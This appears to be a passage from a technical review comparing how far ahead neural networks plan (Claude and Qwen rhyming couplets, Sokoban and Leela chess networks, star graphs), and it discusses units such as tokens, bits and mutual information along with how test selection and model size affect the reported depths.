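Lindsey and colleagues looked for a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku and then changed that plan. They asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To see how it did this, they broke the model's activations down into features, as Lin and colleagues did for a chess network. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, which ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the closing sound of "grab it" had activated them.

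The rabbit features also influenced the words before the rhyme. They activated comparison features, which are usually active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers turned the rabbit features down, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison.

They also tried replacing both planned words with "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". They made this edit at different tokens, one at a time, and it changed the ending only at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "green" or "rabbit" made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. One poem about moonlight ended with "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In another, the rabbit injection produced "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

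This is strong evidence of planning in the poems where it works, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or its plan may not have shown up in the features. They present their cases as existence proofs because their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model therefore sometimes plans about one line of verse ahead, but nobody has shown that this is its usual distance or its limit.

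### Planning forwards and backwards

The rabbit features meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation causes the model to write a particular word at least two tokens later. In backward planning, it shapes the words before that one. If a model already represents "Austin" after "The capital of Texas", and removing this representation stops it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, that would be forward planning. It would not be backward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called.

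Their "accountant" example comes from their simplest test, which uses the shortest distance the definition allows. The model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The test has 458 such descriptions, of which 353 should be followed by "a" and 105 by "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the researchers scored the two articles separately.

All the Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, did well when the correct article was "a". When it was "an", the two smallest models never wrote it, the 4- and 8-billion models were sometimes right, and the 14-billion model was right more than 80% of the time. The small models failed even though they could work out the answers. In a similar test with "is" and "are", they calculated the right number but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

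Features for the planned noun were active before the article. When Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero, the models became less likely to write "an" where it was correct. When they multiplied the features by five in cases that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither edit had much effect where "a" was correct. The mid-sized models seem to have the beginnings of the mechanism, but it is often too weak to overcome the general tendency to write "a".

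Hanna and Ameisen found similar features for "an accountant" and "is 1 dog left". A model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would require no planning, but they argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left".

### Weak plans in Qwen-3's couplets

A couplet requires planning over a longer distance, and the same models showed much less planning here. The 14-billion-parameter model found a correct rhyme for about 60% of first lines, but it began the second line with little sign of a plan. Towards the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Turning these features up near the start of the second line made the rhyme come more than two tokens early, so the model probably hadn't planned where the rhyme would fall.

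To test forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features representing the rhyme sound at the end of the first line with those for a different sound. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time.

The test of backward planning compared two versions of the second line, both without the last word. The model had written one version normally and the other after the swap. If it had prepared for the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more likely after the version written with the swap. With the swap still in force, the new rhyme was equally likely after both.

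The results included signs of shorter plans. In some couplets, features for a specific word such as "night" were active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers amplified such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote fitting phrases such as "a recurring dream". But even for the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

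### A more positive verdict from 23 models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and concluded that implicit planning is universal. They define planning more loosely, requiring only that a representation encode some property of the later word, such as its rhyme sound.

A steering vector can change the rhyme a model uses. The vector is the difference between the model's average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and its average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick". Adding it to the activations at one token of a new poem pushes the model from one rhyme to the other. Except in a few models that rhyme poorly even without steering, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

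The researchers tested for backward planning by having models regenerate the rhyming word. One model had followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers removed the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete what was left. If it chooses a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, the rest of the second line must make that sound more likely. All the models chose rhyming words more often than chance. Lines written under steering made the new rhyme more likely by about as much as normal lines did for the original one.

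### Where an edit changes the rhyme

Ma and Rui use separate terms for information that a probe can read and information that the model uses. A place in the network has a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe predicts the coming rhyme much better there than at other tokens. It is a *causally active planning site* if patching in activations from a poem with a different rhyme changes the rhyme that the model writes.

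The rhyme that their probes could read at the newline was on average eight tokens away. In ordinary text, probes for a token eight places ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies, so the result is specific to verse. (The distance over which activations carry information varies between tasks in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) too.)

In the patching tests, Ma and Rui replaced the activations of one token in every layer. The table shows how often four of the models then switched to the new rhyme:

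| Model | At the last word of the first line | At the newline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Each figure comes from 100 completions but only five pairs of poems, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the contrast at the newline is too large for this uncertainty to matter. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the newline around layer 30 of 62, and five attention heads carry most of it.

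### Why the verdicts differ

Maar and colleagues largely agree with Ma and Rui on where steering works. Steering at the last word worked in all the models, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, an older model that Ma and Rui didn't test.

Maar and colleagues treat an effect at the last word as forward planning, while Ma and Rui take it to mean that the model keeps referring back to the word it has to rhyme with. Ma and Rui's reading seems safer, because changing the activations for "brick" is much like changing the word itself. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the line would also respond to this edit.

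The two tests of backward planning measure different things, which could explain their conflicting results. Definitions can't explain the conflict, and neither can the choice of models, since both groups tested Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two versions of the line, so any help from the words themselves had to show up on top of that push. Maar and colleagues removed both the push and the first line, which left the words of the second line as the only clue. A line that slightly favours its rhyme could therefore pass Maar and colleagues' regeneration test but make no visible difference in Hanna and Ameisen's test.

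The regeneration test is also compatible with very short plans. One of Maar and colleagues' example lines ends with "day and the night". After "day and the", nearly any model would write "night", even if nothing before "day" had prepared for it. Plans this short fit the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found. They also fit the behaviour of Gemma2 9B, where the two attention heads that carry the rhyme plan mostly affect words towards the end of the line.

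Some preparation starts earlier. In one example from Gemma3 27B, steering changed the most probable second word of the line from "it" to "all", although the change in the probabilities was small at that point. The two sets of results are compatible if most open models prepare only the last few words before a rhyme and some models shape more of the line.

The groups also disagree about how large a model has to be to plan. Maar and colleagues found planning in models with one billion weights or more, partly by steering answers to simple questions, for example from "an elephant" to "a whale". The share of answers with "an" moved in the intended direction in all 23 models. But they had kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer, and each prompt contained one solved example with "a" and another with "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave a single random example, which usually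 had "a". They also measured how often a model got the article right, which is a harder test than whether an edit shifts the proportions. Much of the gap between the two thresholds, 1 and 14 billion weights, probably comes from these differences in the tests.

Claude may really differ from the open models. Lindsey and colleagues could often choose the exact word Claude wrote at the end of a line. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards either "light" or "night", they changed the word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. But the two groups used different tools to steer the models. Independent researchers also can't repeat the Claude experiments, because the model is closed.

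### Counting the distance in one couplet

Even if all these groups agreed on what counts as a plan, they would still have to decide how to measure its length. Ma and Rui give the example of a first line that ends in "a sudden sense of fright," followed by "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, treats the comma and the line break as one token in Qwen and Llama but as two in Gemma. If every word in the second line is a single token, the distances to "night" are:

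| How to count | Qwen and Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| tokens from "fright" | 9 | 10 |
| tokens from the newline | 8 | 8 |
| tokens from the newline, leaving out the next one | 7 | 7 |
| words from "fright" | 8 | 8 |
| lines | 1 | 1 |

Researchers could reasonably leave out the next token, because every language model predicts it. The first two rows alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose researchers measure from the earliest token at which an edit changes the rhyme, which is "fright" in both Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. Gemma's depth is then 10 and Qwen's is 9, and they differ only because Gemma's tokenizer makes the comma a separate token. If researchers measure from the latest such token, which is the newline in Gemma, Qwen's depth is 9 and Gemma's is 8. Gemma would then get the smaller depth because it has carried the rhyme forward to the newline, which is the better evidence of a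 plan.

Many rhyming words also consist of several tokens. In Maar and colleagues' data, 72% of rhyming words are single tokens for Gemma2, but only 51% are for Llama and Qwen. Gemma2's tokenizer splits "despair" into "des" and "pair". When a line ends with this word, anyone measuring planning depth has to decide whether the plan extends to the first token or to the second, which contains the rhyme.

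A wordier line also increases the distance. If the second line were "and hoped that dawn would finally end the long and dreadful night", the rhyme would be 12 tokens from the newline instead of eight. The model would have to retain the same target for four more tokens, but the target would be no harder to find.

### A distant word in a single step

The model has to find a word that rhymes with "fright" and suits the subject. It can do this before choosing the line's first word, because none of the words between "fright" and "night" is a step towards finding "night". In the simplest case, a plan that reaches eight tokens ahead therefore takes one dependent step. In a star graph with arms of eight edges, a model that traces the path one edge at a time needs at least seven dependent steps.

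The model has to do further work to choose words that lead up to "night", but its choice of "night" doesn't depend on those words. For most of the distance, the model only has to store its target, as the Sokoban network does with a distant arrow.

The next token can require more steps than one that comes much later. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", which is only one token ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found that it gets there in two dependent steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, although a more direct association also contributes. When they replaced the model's features for Texas with those for California, it wrote "Sacramento".

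The couplet has a greater planning depth than the Dallas question when depth is measured in tokens, by 8 to 1. The Dallas question is deeper in dependent steps, by 2 to 1, if finding a rhyme takes one step, but the two are tied if the model has to identify the sound of "fright" before it can look for a matching word.

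## How much choice each step contains

Planning depths of seven plies in chess and 50 steps in Sokoban also differ in how many options each step offers. A chess player usually has dozens of legal moves, while a Sokoban player can walk in at most four directions. One way to account for this is to compare the number of possible sequences instead of the number of steps. With *b* options at each of *d* steps, there are *b*^*d* possible sequences.

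These numbers quickly become unwieldy, so it helps to express them in bits. One bit is the amount of choice between two options, and three bits are enough to pick one of eight. Picking one of *N* options takes log₂ *N* bits, so a whole sequence takes

log₂(*b*^*d*) = *d* × log₂ *b* bits.

Measuring plans in bits solves the renaming problem because the total stays the same when moves are grouped into larger actions. Suppose a piece can move one square in any of four directions, and a designer starts counting every two one-square moves as one action. A plan of 12 actions becomes a plan of 6, but each new action has 16 options instead of 4. Choosing among 4 options takes 2 bits and choosing among 16 takes 4, so the plan contains 24 bits under either count (12 × 2 or 6 × 4).

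The formula assumes that every step has the same number of options, that every option deserves to be counted, and that no two sequences lead to the same position. All three assumptions fail in chess and Sokoban, though to different extents. When the number of options varies, using the average can be misleading. If a player has 69 legal moves and the opponent then has only one reply, the average is 35. Two steps with 35 options each would give 10.3 bits, but there are only 69 possible sequences, or 6.1 bits.

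### Chess and Sokoban change places

*A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) puts the average number of legal moves in a chess position at about 35. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2025) reports that Claude Shannon estimated about 30. The difference hardly matters in bits, since seven plies contain 36 bits of choice with 35 options per ply and 34 bits with 30. If only the player's own four moves count, 35 options per move give 21 bits.

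For Sokoban, Junghanns and Schaeffer report an average of 12 options, with a range from 0 to 136. They count only pushes, in mazes of up to 20 by 20 squares. The networks' levels have four boxes, so at most 16 pushes are possible at any point. The depth of 50 counts walking as well as pushes. Each step has four possible directions, or 2 bits, so 50 steps come to 100 bits.

This includes walking into walls and turning back after every step, so much of it is not choice in any useful sense. A fairer count treats each straight run of pushes as one choice. The invented Sokoban solution from earlier has 50 moves, made up of six such runs and the walking between them. On an eight-by-eight floor, a box has at most seven other squares in its row and seven in its column, so four boxes offer at most 56 different runs. Each run therefore contains at most 5.8 bits of choice, and all six contain at most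 35. Spread over 50 moves, 35 bits gives an effective branching factor of about 1.6. Walls and other boxes reduce it further. If they left 29 of the 56 runs available on average, the effective branching factor would be 1.5 and the solution would contain 29 bits.

| What counts as a choice | Choices | Options each | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess: every ply | 7 | 35 | 36 |
| Chess: the player's own moves | 4 | 35 | 21 |
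| Sokoban: every step | 50 | 4 | 100 |
| Sokoban: every push | 21 | 12 (average for larger levels) | 75 |
| Sokoban: every straight run | 6 | at most 56 | at most 35 |
| Sokoban: every step, useful options only | 50 | 1.5 | 29 |

Counting every legal option, the Sokoban network's total is 100 bits and Leela's is 36. Counting only 1.5 useful options per Sokoban step reduces the network's total to 29 bits, below Leela's 36. If only Leela's own moves are then counted, its total falls to 21 bits and the Sokoban network's is again higher. With all seven of Leela's plies counted, the two totals are equal at just under 1.65 useful options per Sokoban step, so the order depends on whether a Sokoban player has 1.5 or 1.7. Nobody has measured this for the levels behind the figure of 50.

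Removing the useless options from Sokoban but not from chess is also unfair, because many of the 35 legal chess moves are blunders. If three moves per ply are worth considering, seven plies contain only 11 bits of choice, and the Sokoban network's plan contains more than that even at 1.5 options per step.

There is no obvious place to stop removing options. The chess puzzles have only one good move for the player at each turn, so the choices of a player who already knew the good moves would contain zero bits. The effective branching factor therefore depends on the player's knowledge as well as the game.

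Junghanns and Schaeffer's solving program shows how large this effect can be. They gave it a table of unsolvable box arrangements within a four-by-five area. Consulting this table before each push reduced the branching factor by 20% on average, which over 21 pushes would cut the number of sequences by a factor of about 108. Treating the movement of a box from the entrance of a target area to a target as a single move helped even more, because the program ignores all other moves when this one is available. On one level, this reduced the search from over 20 million positions to 333. A measure of depth based on the program's remaining options would therefore have changed with the program, even though the level was the same.

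### Many paths, few positions

Going up and then right usually leads to the same square as going right and then up, but a tree counts these as separate sequences. In Sokoban, this inflates the count enormously. Four boxes can stand on 64 squares in

64! / (60! × 4!) = 635,376

ways, and the player can stand on any of the other 60 squares. That makes about 38 million arrangements at most, compared with 4^50, or about 10^30, paths of 50 steps. From the 13th step on, there are more paths than arrangements for them to lead to. Specifying one arrangement takes 25 bits, a quarter of the 100 bits for the path.

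If every tree exaggerated to the same degree, this wouldn't affect a ranking. But figures that Junghanns and Schaeffer give for three puzzles show that the degree varies widely. The number of sequences in this table is calculated from their average number of options and average solution length:

| Puzzle | Options | Solution length | Sequences | Positions (upper bound) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
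| Rubik's Cube | 13.35 | 18 | 10^20 | 10^19 |
| Sliding puzzle with 24 tiles | 2.37 | over 100 | over 10^37 | 10^25 |
| Sokoban, 20 by 20 squares | 12 | 260 | 10^281 | 10^98 |

For Rubik's Cube, the number of move sequences is close to the number of positions. For Sokoban, the number of sequences has almost three times as many digits as the number of positions. This is why a Sokoban program benefits from a transposition table, a record of positions that it has already examined. An early version of Junghanns and Schaeffer's program solved five of their 90 test levels within its search limit with a transposition table, and none without one.

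Counting positions instead of paths can't distinguish the depth of a 20-step plan from that of a 50-step plan, because the upper limit of 38 million is the same for both. The number of positions is also a poor guide to difficulty. Junghanns and Schaeffer gave a small level with two boxes to Blackbox, a prize-winning general planning program. The boxes could be arranged in only 903 ways, but Blackbox took 90 seconds.

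When researchers probed the Sokoban network's activations, they found a map of arrows with no times attached. This map fits neither count, because it isn't a path of 50 steps or a single arrangement of the boxes.

### Alpha-beta pruning

A chess program can ignore most of the tree and still find the best move to a given depth. Suppose it finds that one move for White keeps the game level. It then examines a second move, and the first reply it tries wins White's rook. The program can drop the second move without looking at the other 34 replies. None of them can make the move better for White, since Black is free to take the rook.

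This method is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two scores the program tracks. Alpha is the score the player to move can already guarantee, and beta is the highest score the opponent already has to allow that player. The program abandons a line as soon as it falls outside these bounds.

Marsland traces the idea of pruning back to the 1950s and credits Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore with the most elegant proof of how much it can save. Their analysis appeared as Moore and Knuth (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*. If the program always examines the best move first, the number of final positions it has to evaluate is

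*b*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *b*^⌊*d*/2⌋ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ rounding down. For seven plies with 35 options each, this gives

35⁴ + 35³ − 1 = 1,543,499

positions instead of about 64 billion, a reduction by a factor of about 42,000.

The first term counts the lines that cover all of White's options at its four moves, with one good reply by Black to each. These lines show that White can't do better than the result found. The second term counts the lines that cover all of Black's options at its three moves, with White playing its best move each time. These show that White can guarantee at least that result. One line is in both groups, so we subtract 1.

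The reduced tree corresponds to 20.6 bits, almost the same as the figure for White's own four moves, because 35⁴ makes up nearly the whole sum. This isn't a good reason to use 21 bits for Leela instead of 36, because the full saving requires the program to examine the best move first in every position, and a program that could always do this would hardly need to search. Alpha-beta pruning also relies on there being an opponent, so it can't reduce the Sokoban tree in the same way.

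The smaller number is no better an estimate of how many positions Leela's network examines. Experiments by Jenner and colleagues and by Cruz found traces of one or two lines of play in its activations, but they don't show that it examines 1.5 million positions or that it prunes a search tree at all.

### Long plans with little choice

A star graph contains only one decision, the choice of an arm. With ten arms, that choice contains log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. The total is the same whether the arms have three edges or 20, because each later step has only one option and adds log₂ 1, or 0, bits.

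A single chess ply with 35 options contains 5.1 bits of choice. Ranking by bits would therefore put a player who looks only at the next chess move above a model that traces an arm of 20 edges. This is clearly wrong if the purpose is to measure how far ahead a system can work something out, because bits do not count the model's dependent steps.

Ignoring steps without a choice seems right for a straight corridor in Sokoban, but in the star graph it leaves out most of the work. When *b* is 1, *d* × log₂ *b* is zero whether the forced step is obvious or takes effort to find.

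### Vocabulary and real uncertainty

The number of possible tokens is an even worse guide to choice in text than the number of legal moves is in chess. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token could contain up to 15.6 bits of choice, and the eight tokens from a line break to a rhyme could contain up to 125 bits. By this measure, the couplet would rank above 50 Sokoban steps with four options each, which contain at most 100 bits.

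Most of those 50,000 tokens make no sense at any given point, however. A better measure is entropy, which takes account of how probable each option is:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

The sum covers all the tokens, and *p* is each token's probability. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 90% and divides the remaining 10% equally among 1,000 others. The entropy is about 1.5 bits, the same as for a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Eight such tokens would contain about 12 bits, less than a tenth of the figure based on vocabulary.

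Using a model's own probabilities creates a new problem, because models that predict the text better are usually less uncertain. If a weaker model had an entropy of 3 bits per token, its eight-token plan would contain 24 bits, twice as many as the better model's plan. The weaker model would appear to plan further ahead only because its predictions were less certain.

The entropy of the tokens before a planned word may also have little to do with the plan. If 32 suitable words rhyme with "fright" and are equally likely, choosing "night" takes 5 bits, however many tokens come before it.

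### Bits shared between present and future

The calculations so far count options without showing whether a network has any information about them. *Internal Planning in Language Models* takes a more direct approach and estimates how much a network's activations before its first output token have in common with its later states. The measure is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

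*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))].

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often *a* and *b* occur together. If *A* is a fair coin toss and *B* is a copy of the result, they share 1 bit. If *B* is a separate toss, they share none.

Researchers can't apply this formula directly to activations because there are too many. In one task, the activations before the first output token contain about 590,000 numbers on average. The researchers therefore trained one compressor to assign each set of these activations to one of 256 codes, and another to assign the final-layer state behind each later token to one of 64. They trained both to reconstruct the original activations from the codes. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and put these frequencies into the formula.

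Unlike a probe, neither compressor is trained to predict the future, so it cannot learn the answer during training. In tests on artificial data with known mutual information, the estimates were in the right order and became more accurate with more codes.

The researchers trained small transformers on an invented grammar and on path-finding, then divided each result by the largest value in the same experiment. For the grammar, the information shared with later states fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. A larger model with over 300 million weights showed the same pattern.

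In path-finding, by contrast, when the path had two nodes between the start and the goal, the early activations shared more information with the state behind the second node than with the state behind the first. The researchers suggest that the network works backwards from the goal. With four nodes in between, the shared information stayed comparatively high along the path. Training the networks to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference across the tasks.

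For ordinary text, the researchers found that activations from the most recent block of 16 tokens and the last layers were the most informative about the next few tokens. This result describes how far back the useful information lies, so it doesn't give a planning depth for text.

### Information about the path not taken

Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and at least one decoy that started in the same place but didn't reach the goal. The paths shared no nodes between their endpoints. For problems that the network solved, the researchers compared the information in its early activations about the correct path it didn't take with the information about a decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the activations contain more about the unused correct path:

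| Training | Two nodes in between | Four nodes in between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| predicting the next token | 7.60 | 1.45 |
| predicting several tokens | 6.29 | 1.82 |

The researchers take this as evidence that the networks are aware of alternatives. The networks seem to distinguish the unused correct path from a decoy, but they could do this without comparing the two correct paths. A network that traces back from the goal would find both correct paths and never reach the decoy.

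The lower ratios for longer paths are also hard to interpret. For short paths, the researchers compressed the whole path into a single code. For long ones, they measured the information about each node separately and took the average. Some of the drop from 7.60 to 1.45 could come from this change of method.

The same task shows that the nominal number of options can reveal little about the actual choice. The researchers count 28⁴ conceivable long paths, or about 19 bits. Only two paths are correct, so a network that has ruled out the rest has 1 bit of choice left.

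### Whether the values carry over between tasks

The researchers rule out mutual information, which is measured in bits, as a common unit for planning, and limit their claims to "within-setting trends". One reason is that the number of codes caps the measured information. With 64 codes for each later state, it can't exceed 6 bits, however much information the original activations share.

Dividing each value by the largest in its experiment removes the unit. In an invented example, one network's early activations share 3 bits with its next state and 0.6 bits with its state ten tokens later, which gives a normalised value of 0.2. For a second network doing a different task, the figures are 0.5 and 0.4 bits, which gives 0.8. The second network appears to look much further ahead, although its early activations share fewer bits with the distant state.

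Even a perfect estimate in bits would have the same weakness as a probe. If a model keeps adding two to a starting number that varies, its early activations could share as much information with the hundredth term as with the next one.

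## Test difficulty, model size and computation

A depth figure in any unit also depends on which puzzles the researchers picked and how much computation the network had done before they looked inside it. Both differ so much between studies that they could explain a large part of the gap between 50 and 7.

### Which puzzles count

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the one in forty that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. They also used the weaker network to choose the altered boards for patching. They generated many small random changes to a position and kept those that had a large effect on Leela's choice and a small effect on the weaker network's.

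Filtering the puzzles is a sensible way to find out whether Leela ever looks ahead, and the researchers don't claim that it does so in every position. But the filters changed the mix of puzzles, which makes the filtered set poorly suited to finding a typical depth. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 47% of the original puzzles and 83% of the filtered ones, and the evidence of look-ahead is stronger in puzzles of this kind. A random sample of chess positions would probably give weaker results, if only because many positions need no look-ahead.

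For Blocksworld, Men and colleagues kept only test problems with one shortest solution and probed only plans that the model had completed correctly. As in the chess puzzles, the future steps are fixed in advance, which makes them easier to predict.

The Sokoban levels come in three grades: ordinary, medium and hard. Guez and colleagues, who designed the network, graded them by collecting levels that successively better-trained networks of this design couldn't solve. The network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained solves 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium ones. Their main probes used hard levels, sampled at random without requiring that the network solve them. Solved levels weren't necessary because the Sokoban probe predicts where the network will push a box. The chess and Blocksworld probes instead predict the correct continuation, which makes sense as a target only if the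 network is likely to find it.

Xu and colleagues generated their star graphs at random and counted every answer, so their scores include failures, which the chess and Blocksworld studies left out.

### What selecting on success does to a figure

The Blocksworld probe's accuracy of 0.51 for the sixth answer applies only to the 61% of plans that the model got right. Suppose the probe did no better than one in six, or about 0.17, on the other 39%. Its accuracy over all plans would then be

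0.61 × 0.51 + 0.39 × 0.17 ≈ 0.38.

At a threshold of 50%, the sixth action would count as planned in the selected plans but not in the full set. If the probe did just as well on the failed plans, selection would make no difference. Either way, the selected data support only the narrower claim that the model represents the sixth action to some extent *when its plan succeeds*, which is how Men and colleagues word their hypothesis.

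In chess, the probe for the third move was at best 79% accurate on the forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones, so restricting the test to solved puzzles seems to raise its accuracy only moderately at that distance. But the forgotten puzzles are also a selected group, since the network had found the right move at some point in all of them. Accuracy might be much lower on puzzles the network never comes close to solving.

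Choosing test levels by difficulty can raise or lower the measured planning depth. Hard Sokoban levels tend to take longer, so they can include a push 50 steps away, but the network may also plan them less accurately. On easy levels, its plans might be more accurate but cover fewer steps because the game ends sooner.

### A limit or only a lower bound

Leela's seven plies are only a minimum because the puzzles end there. The table shows where each test ends:

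| Task | Where the test ends | Reported depth | Result at that depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 6 actions | 6 | accuracy of 0.51 on successful plans |
| Chess | 7 plies | 7 | weak, but better than a random network |
| Couplets | end of the second line | 1 line | the planned word is the last one |
| Sokoban | 120 steps, the time limit | 50 | at least 90% of pushes |
| Star graphs, GPT-5.4 with examples | 8 edges | 7 | better than guessing at 7, but not at 8 |

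Only the star-graph figure is a measured limit, because the test continued until the model failed. The chess, Blocksworld and Sokoban figures are all lower bounds, but the reason is different for Sokoban. Sokoban games could last longer than 50 steps, and the probe still met the 90% threshold at 50 steps, so its reach at that threshold is at least 50.

The rhyme the researchers look for in a couplet is at the end of the second line, so the test can't detect a plan for a third. A test using verse whose first line rhymes with its third could detect planning further ahead.

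Cruz reports no results for chess puzzles longer than seven moves. Nine-move puzzles would be a good test of his view that the seventh move is near the network's limit. If the probe could decode the seventh move in those puzzles but decoded the ninth no better than it does from a random network, seven would be a measured limit for that method. If it could decode the ninth, the lower bound would rise to nine.

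Even a measured limit applies only to the conditions of the test. GPT-5.4's limit was seven edges when it was given examples. Xu and colleagues treat seven as a lower bound on what the model could learn through training, because every other model they tested got at least as far with training as with examples.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested their Sokoban network to failure on levels where boxes must travel through a series of zigzag lanes. They replaced its output layer with probes so that it could play on larger boards. It solved these levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, however much extra time it had. This limit is in board size and route shape, so we can't use it to work out whether the reach of 50 steps could have been 60 on ordinary levels.

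### Parameters and serial layers

Networks with more parameters, as researchers call the weights, can store more. Networks with more serial layers can do more calculations that depend on earlier ones, because each layer has to wait for the one before. It may therefore seem fair to divide each depth by the size of the network or by its number of layers, much as one divides a country's income by its population. The last two columns of this table do so by plain division:

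| Network | Depth | Parameters | Serial layers | Depth per layer | Depth per million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban, DRC(3,3) | 50 steps | 1.29 million | 9 per step | 5.6 | 39 |
| Sokoban, without memory | 50 steps | 3.07 million | 27 | 1.9 | 16 |
| Leela | 7 plies | 109 million | 15 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Trees, small transformer | 5 edges | 1.2 million | 6 | 0.83 | 4.2 |
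| Star graphs, small transformer | 3 edges | 1.6 million | 8 | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| Couplets, Gemma-3-27B | 8 tokens | 27 billion | 62 | 0.13 | 0.0003 |

DRC(3,3) counts as nine layers because its three layers each run three times per step. The Sokoban network without memory starts from scratch at every move and has 27 layers, in nine blocks of three. Its figure of 50 is for medium levels at a threshold of 80%.

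Among the other language models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B each have about 7 billion parameters, and the Qwen models in the star-graph study have between 7 and 32 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 or Claude 3.5 Haiku, so nobody outside these companies could apply either correction to these models.

### Dividing by layers

If depth were proportional to the number of layers, doubling the layers should double the depth. But Xu and colleagues' small transformer reached three edges whether it had 8, 16 or 32 layers, so its depth per layer fell from 0.38 to 0.19 and then 0.09. (Wider layers and more attention heads didn't help either, and some of these versions did worse at three edges.)

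Networks with the same number of layers can also plan to very different depths. Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on different mixes of graphs. One handled 20 edges, or 3.3 per layer, while another did badly at five. Depth per layer therefore reflects training as much as how efficiently a network plans.

It isn't clear how many layers to count for the Sokoban network. The nine layers in the table are those that run for the current step, but the network carries its activations over between steps. The probe data begin only after the fifth step, when 45 layers have already run, and the current step adds nine more. Dividing 50 steps by 54 layers gives 0.93 steps per layer instead of 5.6, which is still above Leela's 0.47. At the twelfth step, the network has run 108 layers and the result is 0.46, just below Leela's. Counting the layers from earlier steps therefore ranks the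 Sokoban network above Leela early in the game and below it later.

Counting every layer since the start of the game can overstate the computation used to form a plan, because once the network has found a route for a box, later layers may only preserve it. Counting only the current step's layers leaves out earlier computation if the plan took several steps to build. A correct count would include only the layers that contributed to the plan, but the studies don't identify them.

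Another problem is that the Sokoban network extends several routes at once, so it could plan the invented four-box solution in four rounds. Without box 3, which accounts for 11 of the 50 moves, the solution would take about 39 moves but still need four rounds. The plan's length per round would drop from 12.5 moves to about 10, even though the longest chain of dependent steps would stay the same.

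The layers also do different amounts of computation. In the Sokoban network, a layer mainly combines information from each square and its immediate neighbours, although the network also passes along a summary of the whole board. An attention head in Leela can bring information from any square to any other in a single layer. A transformer layer also has two parts that run one after the other, attention and a small network applied to each position. As with Sokoban steps, the result depends on the unit chosen. Counting the two parts separately would give the same Leela network 30 layers and a depth per layer of 0.23.

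A smaller Sokoban network shows another flaw in this correction. DRC(1,1) has one layer, which runs once per step, and about 0.99 million parameters. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it also represents a plan, but its probe is worse at predicting distant pushes and it solves fewer levels. Even if it planned only six steps ahead, it would still have a higher depth per layer than DRC(3,3), so the correction would rank the weaker planner higher because it has fewer layers.

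### Dividing by parameters

Parameter count is an even worse basis for a correction. Dividing planning depth by it would give the small star-graph transformer a score over 4,000 times that of Qwen 2.5-7B, although both learned to plan three edges. Most of Qwen's parameters presumably serve purposes irrelevant to the star graph, such as knowledge of languages and facts.

In the Sokoban network, too, the layer sizes imply that only about 450,000 of the 1.29 million parameters are in the three layers that build the plan. Another 820,000 or so are in a single layer that helps turn the plan into a move. The researchers replaced this layer with probes to let the network play on larger boards, and it could still solve many levels. Counting only the planning layers raises the depth per million parameters from 39 to about 112.

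The network also uses each of its three planning layers three times per step. An engineer could store a separate copy of each layer for each use, giving nine layers instead of three. The network would choose the same moves and have the same reach, but its parameter count would rise to about 2.2 million and its depth per million parameters would fall to 23.

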